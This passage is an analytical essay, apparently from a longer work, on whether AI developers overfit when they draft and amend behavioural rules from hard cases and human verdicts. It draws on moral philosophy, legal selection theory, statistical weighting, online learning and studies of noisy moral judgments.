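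Dworkin concludes that reflective equilibrium makes sense only on the constructive model. People who use the method sometimes discard a firm conviction because it doesn't fit their principles. On the natural model, that would be "cooking the evidence", as if a naturalist had rubbed out some awkward footprints. Scientists can dismiss an observation, such as water in the desert that turns out to be a mirage, but they have to explain it, in this case by the laws of optics.

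This argument also seems to count against critics of overfitting, who recommend letting a simple principle overrule some verdicts. It works better against dismissing verdicts as systematic illusions than against dismissing them as small random errors. A mirage is a systematic illusion, and Williamson likewise demands independent evidence of a heuristic before anyone explains away a shared verdict. But an astronomer who draws a smooth curve through a hundred slightly inaccurate readings doesn't have to explain why each one misses the curve, as long as the misses are about as large as the instrument's usual errors. Dworkin's natural model doesn't allow for such errors, because he considers convictions that still seem sound to the people who hold them after careful reflection.

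The constructive model is the more serious challenge. If a principle isn't an estimate of anything, it can't result from mistaking noise for a pattern. On this model, someone who drops a conviction treats it as ineligible for the scheme, not as a false report, and the reasons for wanting a coherent scheme are moral. Dworkin thinks it unfair for officials to act without a general public theory that holds them to consistency, lets other people predict and criticize what they do, and prevents them from appealing to special intuitions that hide prejudice or self-interest. He adds that the model is compatible with objective moral facts but doesn't require them.

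The choice of whose convictions to include in OpenAI's survey looks different on the constructive model. A group can build its scheme from every conviction that any member holds or only from those that all members share. On the natural model, each member would object that the group was using false observations or ignoring accurate ones. This objection doesn't arise on the constructive model, because the group is only looking for the scheme that best accommodates its convictions.

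The other feature is that the method picks the best principle from a short list, the ones people actually compare. Dworkin shows that this may be a poor guide to the truth. Suppose people reject the first of five theories and choose the fifth, but would have preferred a sixth that nobody listed. In practice, the sixth might agree with the first more often than with the fifth. This is a serious problem for anyone seeking moral truth, but not for people who only need the best program they can devise at present, which may be all a developer claims when comparing twenty phrases.

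Dworkin was writing about officials, but his reasons for consistency extend fairly well to a company whose rules govern how an AI system treats very many strangers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws a closer parallel by comparing a judge's precedents to an AI model's training data. Both supply patterns for deciding new cases, and several patterns may fit equally well. Caputo also notes that precedent can bind judges who disagree with it. Precedents differ from data in this respect, because a statistician has no duty to follow a measurement that is probably wrong.

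The long version of the rule about finding people is still a bad rule on the constructive model. Its exceptions for a process server and a marrow patient aren't based on any general policy, so a user who needs a kidney can't tell from them how the system ought to respond. A short rule has the advantage that the public can understand it, and Dworkin notes that Rawls rejected otherwise appealing principles for being too complex. On this model, though, there is no statistical reason to prefer the short rule. Disagreement from new raters is a reason to reconsider the scheme, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad estimate of something.

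Powers cites Dworkin's "natural model" as a name for the view that ethics resembles science, and assumes for simplicity that moral facts exist. She doubts her argument strictly needs this assumption but doesn't develop the point. Some of the harms she describes would also damage a set of principles that people construct rather than discover. Someone who adds a clause to a principle only to get the answer they want has made an unprincipled choice, whether or not moral facts exist. Her complaint about inaccurate predictions is harder to apply to constructed principles, because a prediction can be accurate only if there is something for it to match.

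### One counterexample against a moral law

A different objection accepts that moral truths exist and denies that a good average is enough. Rosen (2017), in *What is a Moral Law?*, considers several accounts of moral laws, all of which give them the same form:

It is normatively necessary that whatever is φ is F.

Here φ stands for non-moral features, such as being a lie told for profit, and F for a moral property, such as being wrong. The law is stated as a kind of necessity, so it covers merely possible cases as well as actual ones. Rosen explores the view that an act is wrong because of its non-moral features together with a law of this kind.

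In a passage that Powers quotes, Rosen considers how to explain why it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. One has to find a feature that distinguishes this case from permissible trolley cases, and a principle on which every act with that feature is wrong. If the principle has counterexamples, "it's back to the drawing board". Someone who cites a principle that holds only most of the time hasn't found what makes the act wrong.

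The standard for a statistical model is its true error, which one can write as

true error = Σ P(x) · e(x),

where P(x) is the probability that case x comes up and e(x) is 1 if the rule gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Suppose a rule about finding people is right about everything except one kind of request, which makes up one in a million. Its true error is 0.000001, which is superb for a model, and a test on 1,000 held-out cases has only about a 0.1% chance of including such a request. As a statement of moral law, the rule is false. Kamm's trolley-and-tractor case will probably never happen, so it adds nothing to the true error, but it could still refute a law. Nor could any amount of successful prediction establish a law, since the added term in the statistical guarantee shrinks as examples accumulate but never reaches zero.

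This argument from universality rules out dismissing a verdict because the case is too rare or bizarre to matter, but it doesn't show that the verdict is true. Only a genuine counterexample refutes a law, and people identify counterexamples through verdicts that are sometimes mistaken. The strict standard is therefore error-fragile in Williamson's sense, and anyone seeking exceptionless laws has more reason than a statistician to worry about errors in the verdicts.

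Powers accepts the strict standard for moral laws but denies that it applies to moral models. Even physicists, who do have laws, rely on the Standard Model of particle physics, which leaves out gravity. She adds that a good moral model narrows the search for laws, because when its predictions are correct, people can rule out any supposed law that implies different answers. Because behavioral principles resemble models, the argument from universality does not affect most of a developer's work.

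Rare cases can still matter a great deal to a developer, and statisticians can account for this by weighting each error by the harm it does. If a mistake that occurs once in a million requests reveals a victim's address to a would-be killer, the developer might count it as ten thousand times as bad as an ordinary mistake. It would then add as much to the expected harm as ordinary mistakes on 1% of all requests.

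Many philosophers who believe in moral principles don't think of them as laws in Rosen's sense. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, discusses W. D. Ross, whose principles are general but defeasible, meaning that other principles can outweigh them. On this view, a promise always gives some reason to keep it, and an emergency in which one ought to break it doesn't refute the principle. A counterexample would be a promise that gave no reason at all to keep it. *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, goes further, denying that principles are generalizations of any kind, partly because they have to explain why certain reasons create obligations.

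### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent moral particularist, thinks most supposed principles have counterexamples of that kind. He holds that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In the marrow case, the user's being the sought man's brother is a reason to help, since siblings are often the best donors. But if a woman has fled a violent family, the same relationship is a reason against helping her brother find her.

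The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that particularists see principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need, and that might even lead people into error. Generalists hold that rational moral thought depends on a suitable supply of principles. *Biting Bullets* notes that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used "particularist" for people who put more weight on judgments about specific cases than on abstract principles. A particularist in this sense can still expect to find true principles. Dancy's particularism is a stronger claim, and if he is right, there may be no general rule behind the judgments for a developer to recover.

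Features that change sides don't prove this on their own. Let a be 1 if the user is a relative and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the person sought has fled the family and 0 otherwise. The formula

a − 2ab

gives kinship a weight of +1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1. Kinship changes sides, but a single fixed rule describes how. Statisticians call the term ab an interaction, and they fit such terms routinely. To rule out general principles, a particularist needs the further claim that no manageable list of interactions is ever complete, because some new circumstance can always reverse the effect again.

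If that claim is true, any rule short enough to write down would ignore some interactions and so be too simple for its subject. The usual advice to prefer a shorter rule would then have no general justification, and this part of the analogy would fail. But twenty yes-or-no features can occur in over a million combinations. If a rule could give each combination its own answer, with no answers favored in advance, verdicts on some combinations would provide no information about the others.

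Even if particularists are right, overfitting would still be possible. They think people with good judgment can handle new cases, but to do so, those people must respond to similarities with cases they already know, and they could respond to the wrong ones. An AI system that learned from verdicts without any written principles could make the same mistake. For instance, it might treat requests about brothers differently from requests about cousins because its examples happened to mention brothers. Particularism is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that written principles overfit than to the claim that a person or an AI system can learn the wrong lesson from cases.

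### When an amendment adds content

Henry Richardson's account of specifying norms bears more directly on how to amend a rule. General norms often leave it unclear what to do in a particular case. In a 1990 article, Richardson proposed that people make a norm more specific by adding clauses about who may do what, to whom, when, why or by what means, instead of weighing norms against each other by intuition. The clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and people should choose between possible specifications by how well each coheres with the other norms they accept. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, presents the method as a way to keep practical applications connected to the foundations of a moral theory. Furlan reports that the method has been widely adopted in bioethics to make general principles more definite.

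On this account, an amendment can do more than record a verdict. One natural way to judge a clause's relevance is to ask whether the original rule's purpose supports it. The rule against locating private people presumably exists to protect them from dangerous or unwelcome contact. The long version's third exception records that raters approved of helping the marrow patient, but it doesn't connect their approval to that purpose. Whether the tissue is marrow or the relative is a brother makes no difference to protecting people from such contact.

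By contrast, an amendment could allow the system to help a user get a message to a relative about a serious medical need, through an intermediary and without revealing where the relative lives. The purpose of the rule supports limiting both the reason for contact and the means, since the relative stays hidden and can ignore the message. The amendment also settles cases that the raters never saw. It permits help for a user who wants to ask an estranged cousin for a kidney. If the marrow patient once beat his brother, the amendment still keeps the brother's address from him, whereas the third exception, read literally, would allow the system to reveal it.

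Both amendments permit help for the marrow patient, and the better one is longer, so neither brevity nor a closer match to the original verdict makes it better. Richardson's account therefore gives a reason to think that one addition will hold in new cases and another won't, which a count of exceptions does not.

But a developer can also adjust a rule's purpose to fit the verdicts. If the rule exists to protect people from unwelcome contact, its purpose counts against the exception for process servers. If it exists to protect people from danger, the exception is harmless, because a process server only hands over papers. A developer who decides what the rule was for after seeing the verdicts can justify almost any exception. Coherence limits this freedom somewhat, since the same purpose must also make sense of the other clauses. Writing the purpose down before collecting verdicts would limit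 it more firmly. Specification used in this way restricts which amendments a developer may consider, much as a penalty restricts which curves a statistician may choose, so it is compatible with the analogy.

Richardson's later work conflicts with the analogy more directly. According to Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, Richardson now holds that gaps or conflicts in morality sometimes leave a question with no determinate answer, and that the moral community can settle it by creating a new norm. First, two people work out together how to respect an unclear right that one of them holds. Others come to accept their solution, and eventually the whole moral community ratifies it.

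The split verdict on the reporter who wants an official's home address might be a case of this kind. A reporter and an official could agree that reporters may send letters to the official's home through an office that keeps the address secret. If morality had left the question open, that arrangement couldn't be a bad estimate of the right answer, because there was no right answer before people settled on one. On Richardson's account, though, the arrangement becomes a moral norm only when the wider community accepts it, so a single developer who wrote it into a rule would only be proposing it.

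## Whether hard cases can serve as a sample

The guarantee for a finite class of rules assumes that the cases used for drafting come from the same source as later requests, and that nobody picks one case in light of another. Developers who revise rules from hard cases violate these assumptions in three ways. They select cases for difficulty, so the collection doesn't resemble what users ask. They write many cases as variants of one another, so a large collection may hold little information. They also write new cases to test the rule's current wording and then change the wording to fit, so the rule's later success on those cases is partly a result of that fitting.

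Because the collected cases were selected, the failure rate among them estimates the wrong quantity. Dependence between cases also makes any estimate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent cases. Adapting a rule to the collected cases makes it look better on them than it will be in use. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Failures on hard cases and in ordinary use

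Suppose that 1 in every 2,000 requests to find someone is a hard case. The current rule gives the wrong answer in 30% of hard cases and in 0.1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is

(1/2,000) × 30% + (1,999/2,000) × 0.1% ≈ 0.115%.

A developer who looked only at hard cases would think the rule failed about 260 times as often as it does. They would also miss the 87% of failures that occur in ordinary requests. Suppose the developer adopts an amendment that halves the failure rate on hard cases but raises it on ordinary requests from 0.1% to 0.11%.

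| Type of request | Number | Failures before the amendment | Failures after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Ordinary | 1,999,000 | 1,999 | 2,199 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 2,299 | 2,349 |

The amendment prevents 150 failures and causes 200. It does more harm than good if it spoils more than about one in 13,000 ordinary requests, and a test made up of hard cases can't detect that.

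Statisticians can correct for selection by weighting. Let p(x) be the probability that a user's request is case x, and q(x) the probability of getting x when drawing from the developer's collection. The loss is 1 when the rule is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

E_p[loss] = E_q[loss × p/q],

where E_p is the average over users' requests and E_q the average over the collection. A case that is ten times as common in the collection as in use counts for a tenth as much. If half the collection is hard cases, each hard case has a weight of 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001, and each ordinary case has a weight of 0.9995/0.5, or 1.999. The weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.001 × 1.999, which comes to 0.115% again.

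The correction fails when q is zero for cases that users do bring. If the collection contains only hard cases, weighting recovers their contribution of 0.015% but misses the contribution of all other cases, because there are none in the collection to weight. Including some ordinary cases doesn't help much. In a collection of 1,000 that is half ordinary, the developer should expect an average of 0.5 failures among the ordinary cases. About 60% of the time there will be none, and the estimate will again be about 0.015%.

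Weighting by group also fails when p, the share of requests that are hard cases, is unknown. If hard cases were really 1 in 200 requests, the overall failure rate would be about 0.25%, hard cases would account for 60% of the failures, and the amendment would be well worth making. Developers can estimate p for broad groups from records of past requests, but they have no such records for invented cases. Weighting also assumes that the collected hard cases are typical of hard cases in general. If they came from users' complaints, the rule will have failed in nearly all of them, whatever its failure rate on hard cases as a whole.

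### When rare cases deserve extra attention

Hard cases can cause most of the total harm, even though they are rare, if failures on them are unusually harmful. In the example, this happens once a failure on a hard case is about seven times as bad as one on an ordinary case. If it is 100 times as bad, hard cases cause 94% of the harm.

That can justify collecting far more hard cases than users bring. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible from a fixed number of verdicts, a developer should divide the verdicts between the groups in proportion to

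p × h × s,

where p is the group's share of requests, h is the harm of one failure, and s is the standard deviation of the loss within the group. With failures on hard cases 100 times as harmful, about 420 of every 1,000 verdicts should go to hard cases. Even with equal harm, hard cases should get about 7 in 1,000, which is 14 times their share of requests, because the rule's answers there are so much less predictable. This kind of oversampling causes no distortion if the developer draws at random within each group and weights the results afterwards.

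Difficulty is a poor guide to harm, though. Raters disagree about whether the system should help the reporter who wants an official's home address, so that case is hard. They agree that it should refuse a user who wants an ex-partner's new address, so that case is easy, but a mistake there could get someone killed. A developer who justifies oversampling by the stakes should therefore choose cases by how much harm a mistake could do.

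### Which disputes reach a court

Judges also make rules from cases that nobody drew at random, and legal scholars have studied how those cases differ from the rest. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) is the starting point for this research. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), Priest and Klein's lasting contribution was to recognize that some disputes are more likely to settle than others, so the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample.

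Priest and Klein place each dispute on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. A point on the line marks the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins any dispute at or beyond it. Each side estimates the dispute's position with some random error and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning. The two sides go to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, C and S are the combined costs of a trial and of a settlement, and J is the amount at stake.

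Suppose a trial would cost an extra 20% of the amount at stake. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's falls one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts that chance at 16%. The gap of 34 percentage points exceeds the extra cost, so they go to trial. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the chances are about 2% and 0.1%, and the dispute settles. The same disagreement about the facts leads to a trial only when the case is close.

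As the two sides' estimates become more accurate, the disputes that go to trial lie closer to the standard. If both sides have equal amounts at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, regardless of the standard or the distribution of all disputes. A similar effect could mislead a developer who always collects the cases nearest the boundary of the current rule. Raters might reject about half of the model's answers both before and after a real improvement, because the collected cases shift with the boundary.

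Klerman and Lee conclude that, under plausible assumptions, plaintiffs' success rate at trial provides some information about the legal standard. Priest and Klein had concluded that it provides none. They assumed that about 99% of American disputes settle, because only about 1% go to trial, but judges dispose of many others on motions. A better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds, so selection is only partial.

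Most studies also find that plaintiffs don't win half of all trials, although unequal stakes could explain this. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found better support for the theory by comparing types of case and judges. Klerman and Lee report that the plaintiffs' success rate was very close to 50% where few cases went to trial and often far from 50% where many did.

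The evidence for selection itself is stronger. Studdert and Mello had experts review medical malpractice claims, including ones that had settled. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century England, where for a time judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no selection, since settlements closely matched the expected value of trial awards.

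Selection can skew the sample in either direction, so the law has no standard correction that a developer could use. Like Studdert and Mello, a developer would have to get verdicts on cases the usual process leaves out, such as a random sample of ordinary requests.

### Making rules from the case at hand

In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that an unrepresentative case distorts a rule even when the judge knows that the rule will govern many others. People judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and the judge has one vivid example in the courtroom. The first case also anchors estimates about later ones, and anchoring persists even when people know about it. The judge also has to decide the case, and may announce whichever rule most directly gives the right result in it.

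One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide when courts should admit expert testimony. The expert blamed a defect for the failure of a tire that was bald and had several poor repairs. Schauer thinks the Court made a rule to deal with bogus experts without any serious data on how many future experts would be bogus. He offers his examples only as proof that such distortion happens, and admits that he may have picked them because they were vivid.

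Schauer also doubts that later cases correct earlier mistakes. A rule that is correct 99% of the time is usually a good rule, but courts mostly hear the other 1%, so they may "mistake the edges of a rule for its center" and keep changing rules that work. A mistaken rule that gives clear answers also discourages litigation, so the cases that would expose the mistake rarely reach a court.

Revising AI rules using hard cases leaves a similar gap. Suppose a rule clearly forbids helping tenants find their landlords, and everyone agrees that it should allow this. A search for doubtful or disputed cases would miss the mistake because this case is neither. OpenAI's survey could have missed such mistakes, because the researchers began with prompts whose ideal answer could be a matter of opinion.

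Schauer proposes deciding early cases narrowly, waiting for several cases before announcing a general rule, and leaving more rulemaking to bodies that can study many cases. He concedes that legislators also react to vivid events, and that people who draft rules without a real case may fixate on an imagined one.

Replies to Schauer mostly dispute how much follows from his argument. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's points about the risks persuasive but thinks his overall judgment of the common law may be too severe. Rachlinski (2006), in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, argues that neither courts nor legislatures have the better method in general. Legislators who work without cases fail to foresee how people will use a law. For example, Congress passed the racketeering statute RICO to fight the mafia, but prosecutors and private parties have since used it in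 many other ways. Rachlinski also thinks that deciding case by case is more likely to produce simple rules, the opposite of what critics of overfitting would expect.

Concrete cases can also help people reason. Rachlinski describes a puzzle in which four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and people must choose which two to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. The answer is E and 8. Fewer than 25% of people solve abstract versions of the puzzle, but about 75% succeed when it is about who in a bar might be drinking under age. Similarly, a drafter who imagines a marrow patient may notice a consequence of the rule that nobody saw in its wording. Hard cases are good for discovering that kind of defect. Schauer's argument applies when people then treat those cases as evidence of how common the defect is.

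Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, makes a related complaint about Gettier's cases, which he calls "rare and weird". When people ordinarily decide whether someone knows something, they consider whether that person is trustworthy and perhaps what evidence that person has. They hardly ever know that the belief is true for a reason unconnected with that evidence. Weinberg infers that people's ability to recognize knowledge isn't well suited to such cases. He cites experiments in which most people denied that the characters had knowledge, but the strength of that response varied with the order of the cases and with irrelevant details. He concludes that these verdicts deserve no special weight and that the definition they are supposed to refute could still be right. If he is right, selecting cases for strangeness fills a collection with those that people judge least reliably.

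### Variants of the same case

Developers often create new cases by changing one detail of an existing one. In one case a user wants an ex-partner's new address, in another the address of the ex-partner's gym, and in a third the name of the school the ex-partner's child attends. If the rule handles one of these badly, it probably handles the others badly too, so a developer learns less from ten variants than from ten unrelated cases.

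For families of m cases each, with a correlation of ρ between the rule's errors on any two cases in the same family, n cases give an average as precise as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 200 cases in 20 families of 10, and a correlation of 0.6, this is 200/6.4, or about 31. If the rule contradicts 20% of the 200 verdicts, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, not the 5.5 points that 200 independent cases would give.

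Writing more variants within each family barely helps. With 100 cases in each of the 20 families, the developer would have 2,000 cases worth about 33 independent ones, and no number of variants could raise that figure above 33.3. Dividing the original 200 cases among 40 families of 5 would raise the figure to about 59. Powers's advice to favor cases that share a simple recipe works against having more families, because such cases tend to form a single family.

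Families of variants are good for finding out which features matter, though bad for measuring how often a rule fails. A developer who wants to know whether it matters that the user is an ex-partner rather than a cousin should keep everything else the same. This makes the comparison more precise: if two cases have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference between them is only 40% of what it would be for unrelated cases.

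Similarities between cases also affect how a developer should hold cases out. If the developer drafts the rule using the address case and tests it on the gym case, the rule may pass only because the two cases are so similar. To find out how the rule does in unfamiliar situations, the developer has to hold out whole families of similar cases.

### Rules written after the verdicts

Norton showed that building a fitted value into a model avoids Akaike's penalty for adjustable parameters. In *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022) explain why the resulting score should not be trusted and when building in a value is legitimate.

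Suppose someone fits a cubic equation, which has four adjustable coefficients, and then treats the best-fitting cubic as a separate model. The new model has nothing left to adjust, so it avoids the four-unit deduction for those coefficients and scores higher than every other polynomial of degree three or lower. Fatollahi and Alishahi simulated this with ten million data sets of 100 points each. On average, the new model's score overestimated its accuracy on new data by 3.9991 units, almost exactly the deduction it had avoided.

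They contrast this with a person who had a reason to propose a particular cubic before seeing the data and then found that it fit best. To approximate this case, they fixed an equation close to the truth in advance and looked only at data sets whose best-fitting cubic was close to it. The average overstatement was then about 0.43 units. The same equation can therefore deserve more or less confidence depending on how someone arrived at it. Someone who built the model after seeing the data would have built a different one if the data had been different, and a parameter count doesn't reflect this.

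A written exception has the same problem. "Except for a process server" contains nothing adjustable, but its agreement with the verdict shows very little, because the drafter wrote it to agree. If the company's legal staff had proposed the exception before anyone collected verdicts, the same agreement would be real evidence for it. A penalty on length would treat the two exceptions alike. Fatollahi and Alishahi therefore require an independent reason for considering each model. They say that data used to build a model can still support it, but more weakly.

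They also warn against adding candidates freely and relying on the scores to weed out bad ones, since a poor candidate may score well by luck. Held-out cases lose their value in the same way. Suppose a developer tests 100 wordings on 50 held-out cases, and each wording has a true error rate of 20%, with all errors independent. The best-scoring wording will be wrong on only 3.6 of the 50 cases on average, so the developer will think its error rate is about 7%.

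With 50 held-out cases, the guarantee's added term rises from 0.17 for one wording fixed in advance to 0.23 for ten. The term grows much faster if the developer writes each new wording after seeing the previous one's score. Fifty cases allow 51 different scores, so the first nine scores could lead to any of about 51^9 final wordings, and the added term rises to 0.62. If the developer learns only whether each wording passed a fixed mark, far fewer wordings are possible and the term is 0.32. Someone who reads the failed cases and writes exceptions for them turns them into drafting cases. The surest remedy is to use a fresh set of cases for each round.

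The choice of cases can also depend on the rule. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model invent scenarios that break a given rule, and human testers do similar work. If each search stops only when it finds a failure, the rule will fail in every case collected, however good it is. The length of the search is more informative. If the same kind of search took about 50 attempts to find a failure in the old wording and 5,000 to find one in the new wording, that would be some evidence of improvement, at least against that kind of search.

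### Learning from an opponent's cases

Online learning, a branch of learning theory, offers the best way to repair the analogy, because its guarantees don't require a random sample. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner answers each one, receives the verdict and may then change its method before the next case. An opponent who knows the method and every rule in the class H may choose the cases.

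The simplest method is the halving algorithm. It keeps every rule in H that agrees with all the verdicts so far and answers each new case the way most of those rules would. Whenever that answer is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the algorithm discards them. After m mistakes, at most |H|/2^m rules remain. If some rule in H is right about every case, that rule is never discarded, so |H|/2^m can't fall below one. The algorithm therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, however many cases arrive. For the 2^20 rules built from twenty optional clauses, the limit is 20.

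One mistaken verdict can ruin this method, because it eliminates the right rule for good. A more forgiving version gives every rule a weight, picks one at random with a probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. After the verdict, it reduces the weight of each rule that was wrong instead of discarding it. With a suitable reduction, the expected number of mistakes over T cases exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most

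√(T ln|H| / 2).

With 2^20 rules and 1,000 cases, the learner should expect to contradict at most about 83 more verdicts than the best rule does, provided it cuts a rule's weight by about 28% each time that rule is mistaken. If the best rule contradicts 50 verdicts, the learner's expected total is therefore at most about 133. Over 10,000 cases, the limit on the excess rises to 263 but falls from 8.3% to 2.6% of the cases. The opponent may know all the weights but must choose the case and the verdict before the learner picks a rule at random.

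For 1,000 cases, the excess of 8.3% is close to the 9% that the finite-class guarantee adds for random samples. Giving up random sampling therefore changes the size of the bound little, but the bound now covers only mistakes on the cases that arrive, compared with the best rule for those cases. If an opponent supplies only hard cases, the bound gives no information about ordinary requests.

The guarantee also requires developers to fix the class of rules in advance, which they rarely do. They might not think of passing on a message through an intermediary until they had read about the marrow patient. They could start with a much larger class and give its rules unequal weights, as in Wilson's version of the finite-class guarantee, but they would still have to define the class before the first case arrived. The method also draws a rule afresh from the whole class for each request, so there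 is no single rule to publish. Two users with the same request could get different answers, which is hard to defend to the user who gets the worse one.

Finally, the learner needs a verdict after every case, including the ones it gets right. Developers usually collect verdicts on a few thousand cases at most, while a deployed system may answer millions of requests. Complaints don't supply the missing verdicts, because a tenant whom the system wrongly refuses may look for the landlord some other way instead of complaining.

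## Whether errors in human verdicts are noise or bias

Hanson and Williamson recommend simpler principles on the grounds that people's verdicts contain errors. McIntyre (2026) argues in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that simplicity protects only against noise, and that philosophers' errors are mostly bias.

McIntyre distinguishes two uses of parsimony, the preference for simpler theories. Scientists make what he calls non-ideal use of it when they avoid complex models because such models tend to fit noise. He thinks science strongly supports this use. But he denies that philosophical data are significantly noisy in the relevant sense. When intuitions are unreliable, he argues, the reason is typically systematic bias, which parsimony doesn't reduce. Philosophers therefore need ideal parsimony, a preference for simplicity that doesn't depend on the danger of fitting noise. He finds only weak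 support for this in science and concludes that philosophers can't justify their use of parsimony by comparing it with scientific practice.

Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, reports that Michael Huemer and Elliott Sober each asked whether the best scientific reasons for preferring simple theories carry over to philosophy, and that both concluded they do not. According to *The Material Theory of Induction*, simplicity helps in choosing a statistical model because random noise obscures the true relation.

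### What averaging removes

Suppose raters score how acceptable it would be to help the process server, from 0 to 100, and the correct score is 50. All the raters share a bias that adds 10 points. Each also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for the mean of n raters is

√(10² + 20²/n).

The error is about 22 for one rater, about 11 for the mean of 25 raters, and 10.2 for the mean of 100. It never falls below 10, however many raters are added. The mean of five raters without the bias would have an error of about 9, which is lower than any number of raters who share the bias could reach.

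A developer who collects many verdicts on each case also can't defend a short rule by saying that the verdicts are noisy. With 400 raters per case, the bias is still 10 points, but the noise in the average score is only about one point, so a long rule has very little noise to fit.

McIntyre's objection matters less to a developer who only wants to predict what people will say. New raters will probably share the bias, so a rule that includes it will predict their scores better than one that doesn't. The objection applies to developers who want the system to do what is right even when most raters are mistaken.

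There is also a reason to distrust long rules that doesn't depend on errors in the verdicts. Suppose all 50 verdicts in a collection are correct. If a rule matches every one of them, the limit on its true error is

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

At 95% confidence, the limit is about 34% with twenty optional clauses and about 20% with ten. A long rule can match every verdict and still fail on new cases because it relies on incidental details, such as the word "address" in the case of the ex-partner. This reason for caution holds even if McIntyre is right that the errors in verdicts are mostly bias.

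### Errors that repeat

Williamson's view that shared heuristics cause many false verdicts seems to support McIntyre. Williamson compares such verdicts to the results of a repeatable experiment whose design has an unnoticed source of systematic error. If philosophers have already caught most individual lapses by checking one another's verdicts, the remaining errors are the systematic kind that McIntyre says simplicity can't reduce.

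Williamson says that a curve fitted through incorrect points will almost certainly miss new data unless the errors are very systematic. Errors from a heuristic that everyone uses may well be that systematic, in which case new verdicts would match the old mistakes.

In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson describes the persistence heuristic, which is to ignore small differences. People can hardly avoid using it, because they can't constantly update everything they know. But it goes wrong over a long series of small steps. Suppose raters agree that the system may tell a user that an ex-partner lives within 100 miles of a certain point. Suppose they also agree that narrowing the distance by one mile never changes whether the system may share it. Together, these verdicts allow the system to say where the ex-partner lives to within a mile, which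 the same raters would forbid.

Adding more raters would probably repeat the contradiction. No rule, however long, can satisfy all of these verdicts, so the developer can at least infer that one of them is false. But many biases produce verdicts that are consistent with one another, leaving no contradiction to notice.

Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, uses two imaginary devices for telling acids from bases to show why the kind of error matters as much as its frequency. One device is right only 51% of the time, but its errors are unbiased and independent, even when it retests the same sample. The majority answer from about 6,800 readings of a sample would be right 95% of the time. The other device is right 95% of the time but always repeats its first answer about a sample, so retesting is useless. If it classifies 15 samples, and every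 pattern of acids and bases was equally likely beforehand, the chance that all 15 answers are right is about 46%.

The 95% device makes errors that repeat within a sample but follow no pattern from one sample to the next. Raters' shared errors could be like this. Suppose the correct score is 50 in each of 20 cases about finding people, and the shared error varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to anything a rule might mention. With 25 raters per case, the average score for a case is typically off by about 10.8 points. A rule with a separate provision for each case preserves all of these errors. A rule that gives every case the same score, the average of all 20, is typically off by only 10.8/√20, or about 2.4 points.

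In this example, a simpler rule reduces errors that adding more raters could not remove. McIntyre's objection is therefore strongest when shared errors follow a pattern across cases. Heuristics probably do produce such patterns, because particular features of a case trigger them. If raters defer to anyone in an official role, they will make similar mistakes about process servers, police officers and inspectors.

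### Asking the same people again

Researchers can measure noise by asking people the same question more than once. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley cases, where harming one person would save several. Participants judged the same acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart, and some changed their judgments between rounds.

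According to an online summary, also called *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), the researchers considered three explanations for this instability and found no evidence for any of them. One was that sacrificial dilemmas are unusually difficult by design, but judgments about them were not unusually unstable compared with retests of other measures of moral judgment. The summary does not rule out measurement error as a cause of the instability.

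*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a later paper by Rehren, compared judgments about these dilemmas with answers to two moral questionnaires. All three were about equally stable on three metrics, and the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds for good reasons. These results are evidence of noise. They also suggest that developers won't necessarily get steadier verdicts by replacing dilemmas with plainer moral questions.

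Two other projects repeated questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes studies of 30 and 82 people who answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some scenarios appearing in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a larger study, in which 404 people gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of past violent crimes, and the same six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

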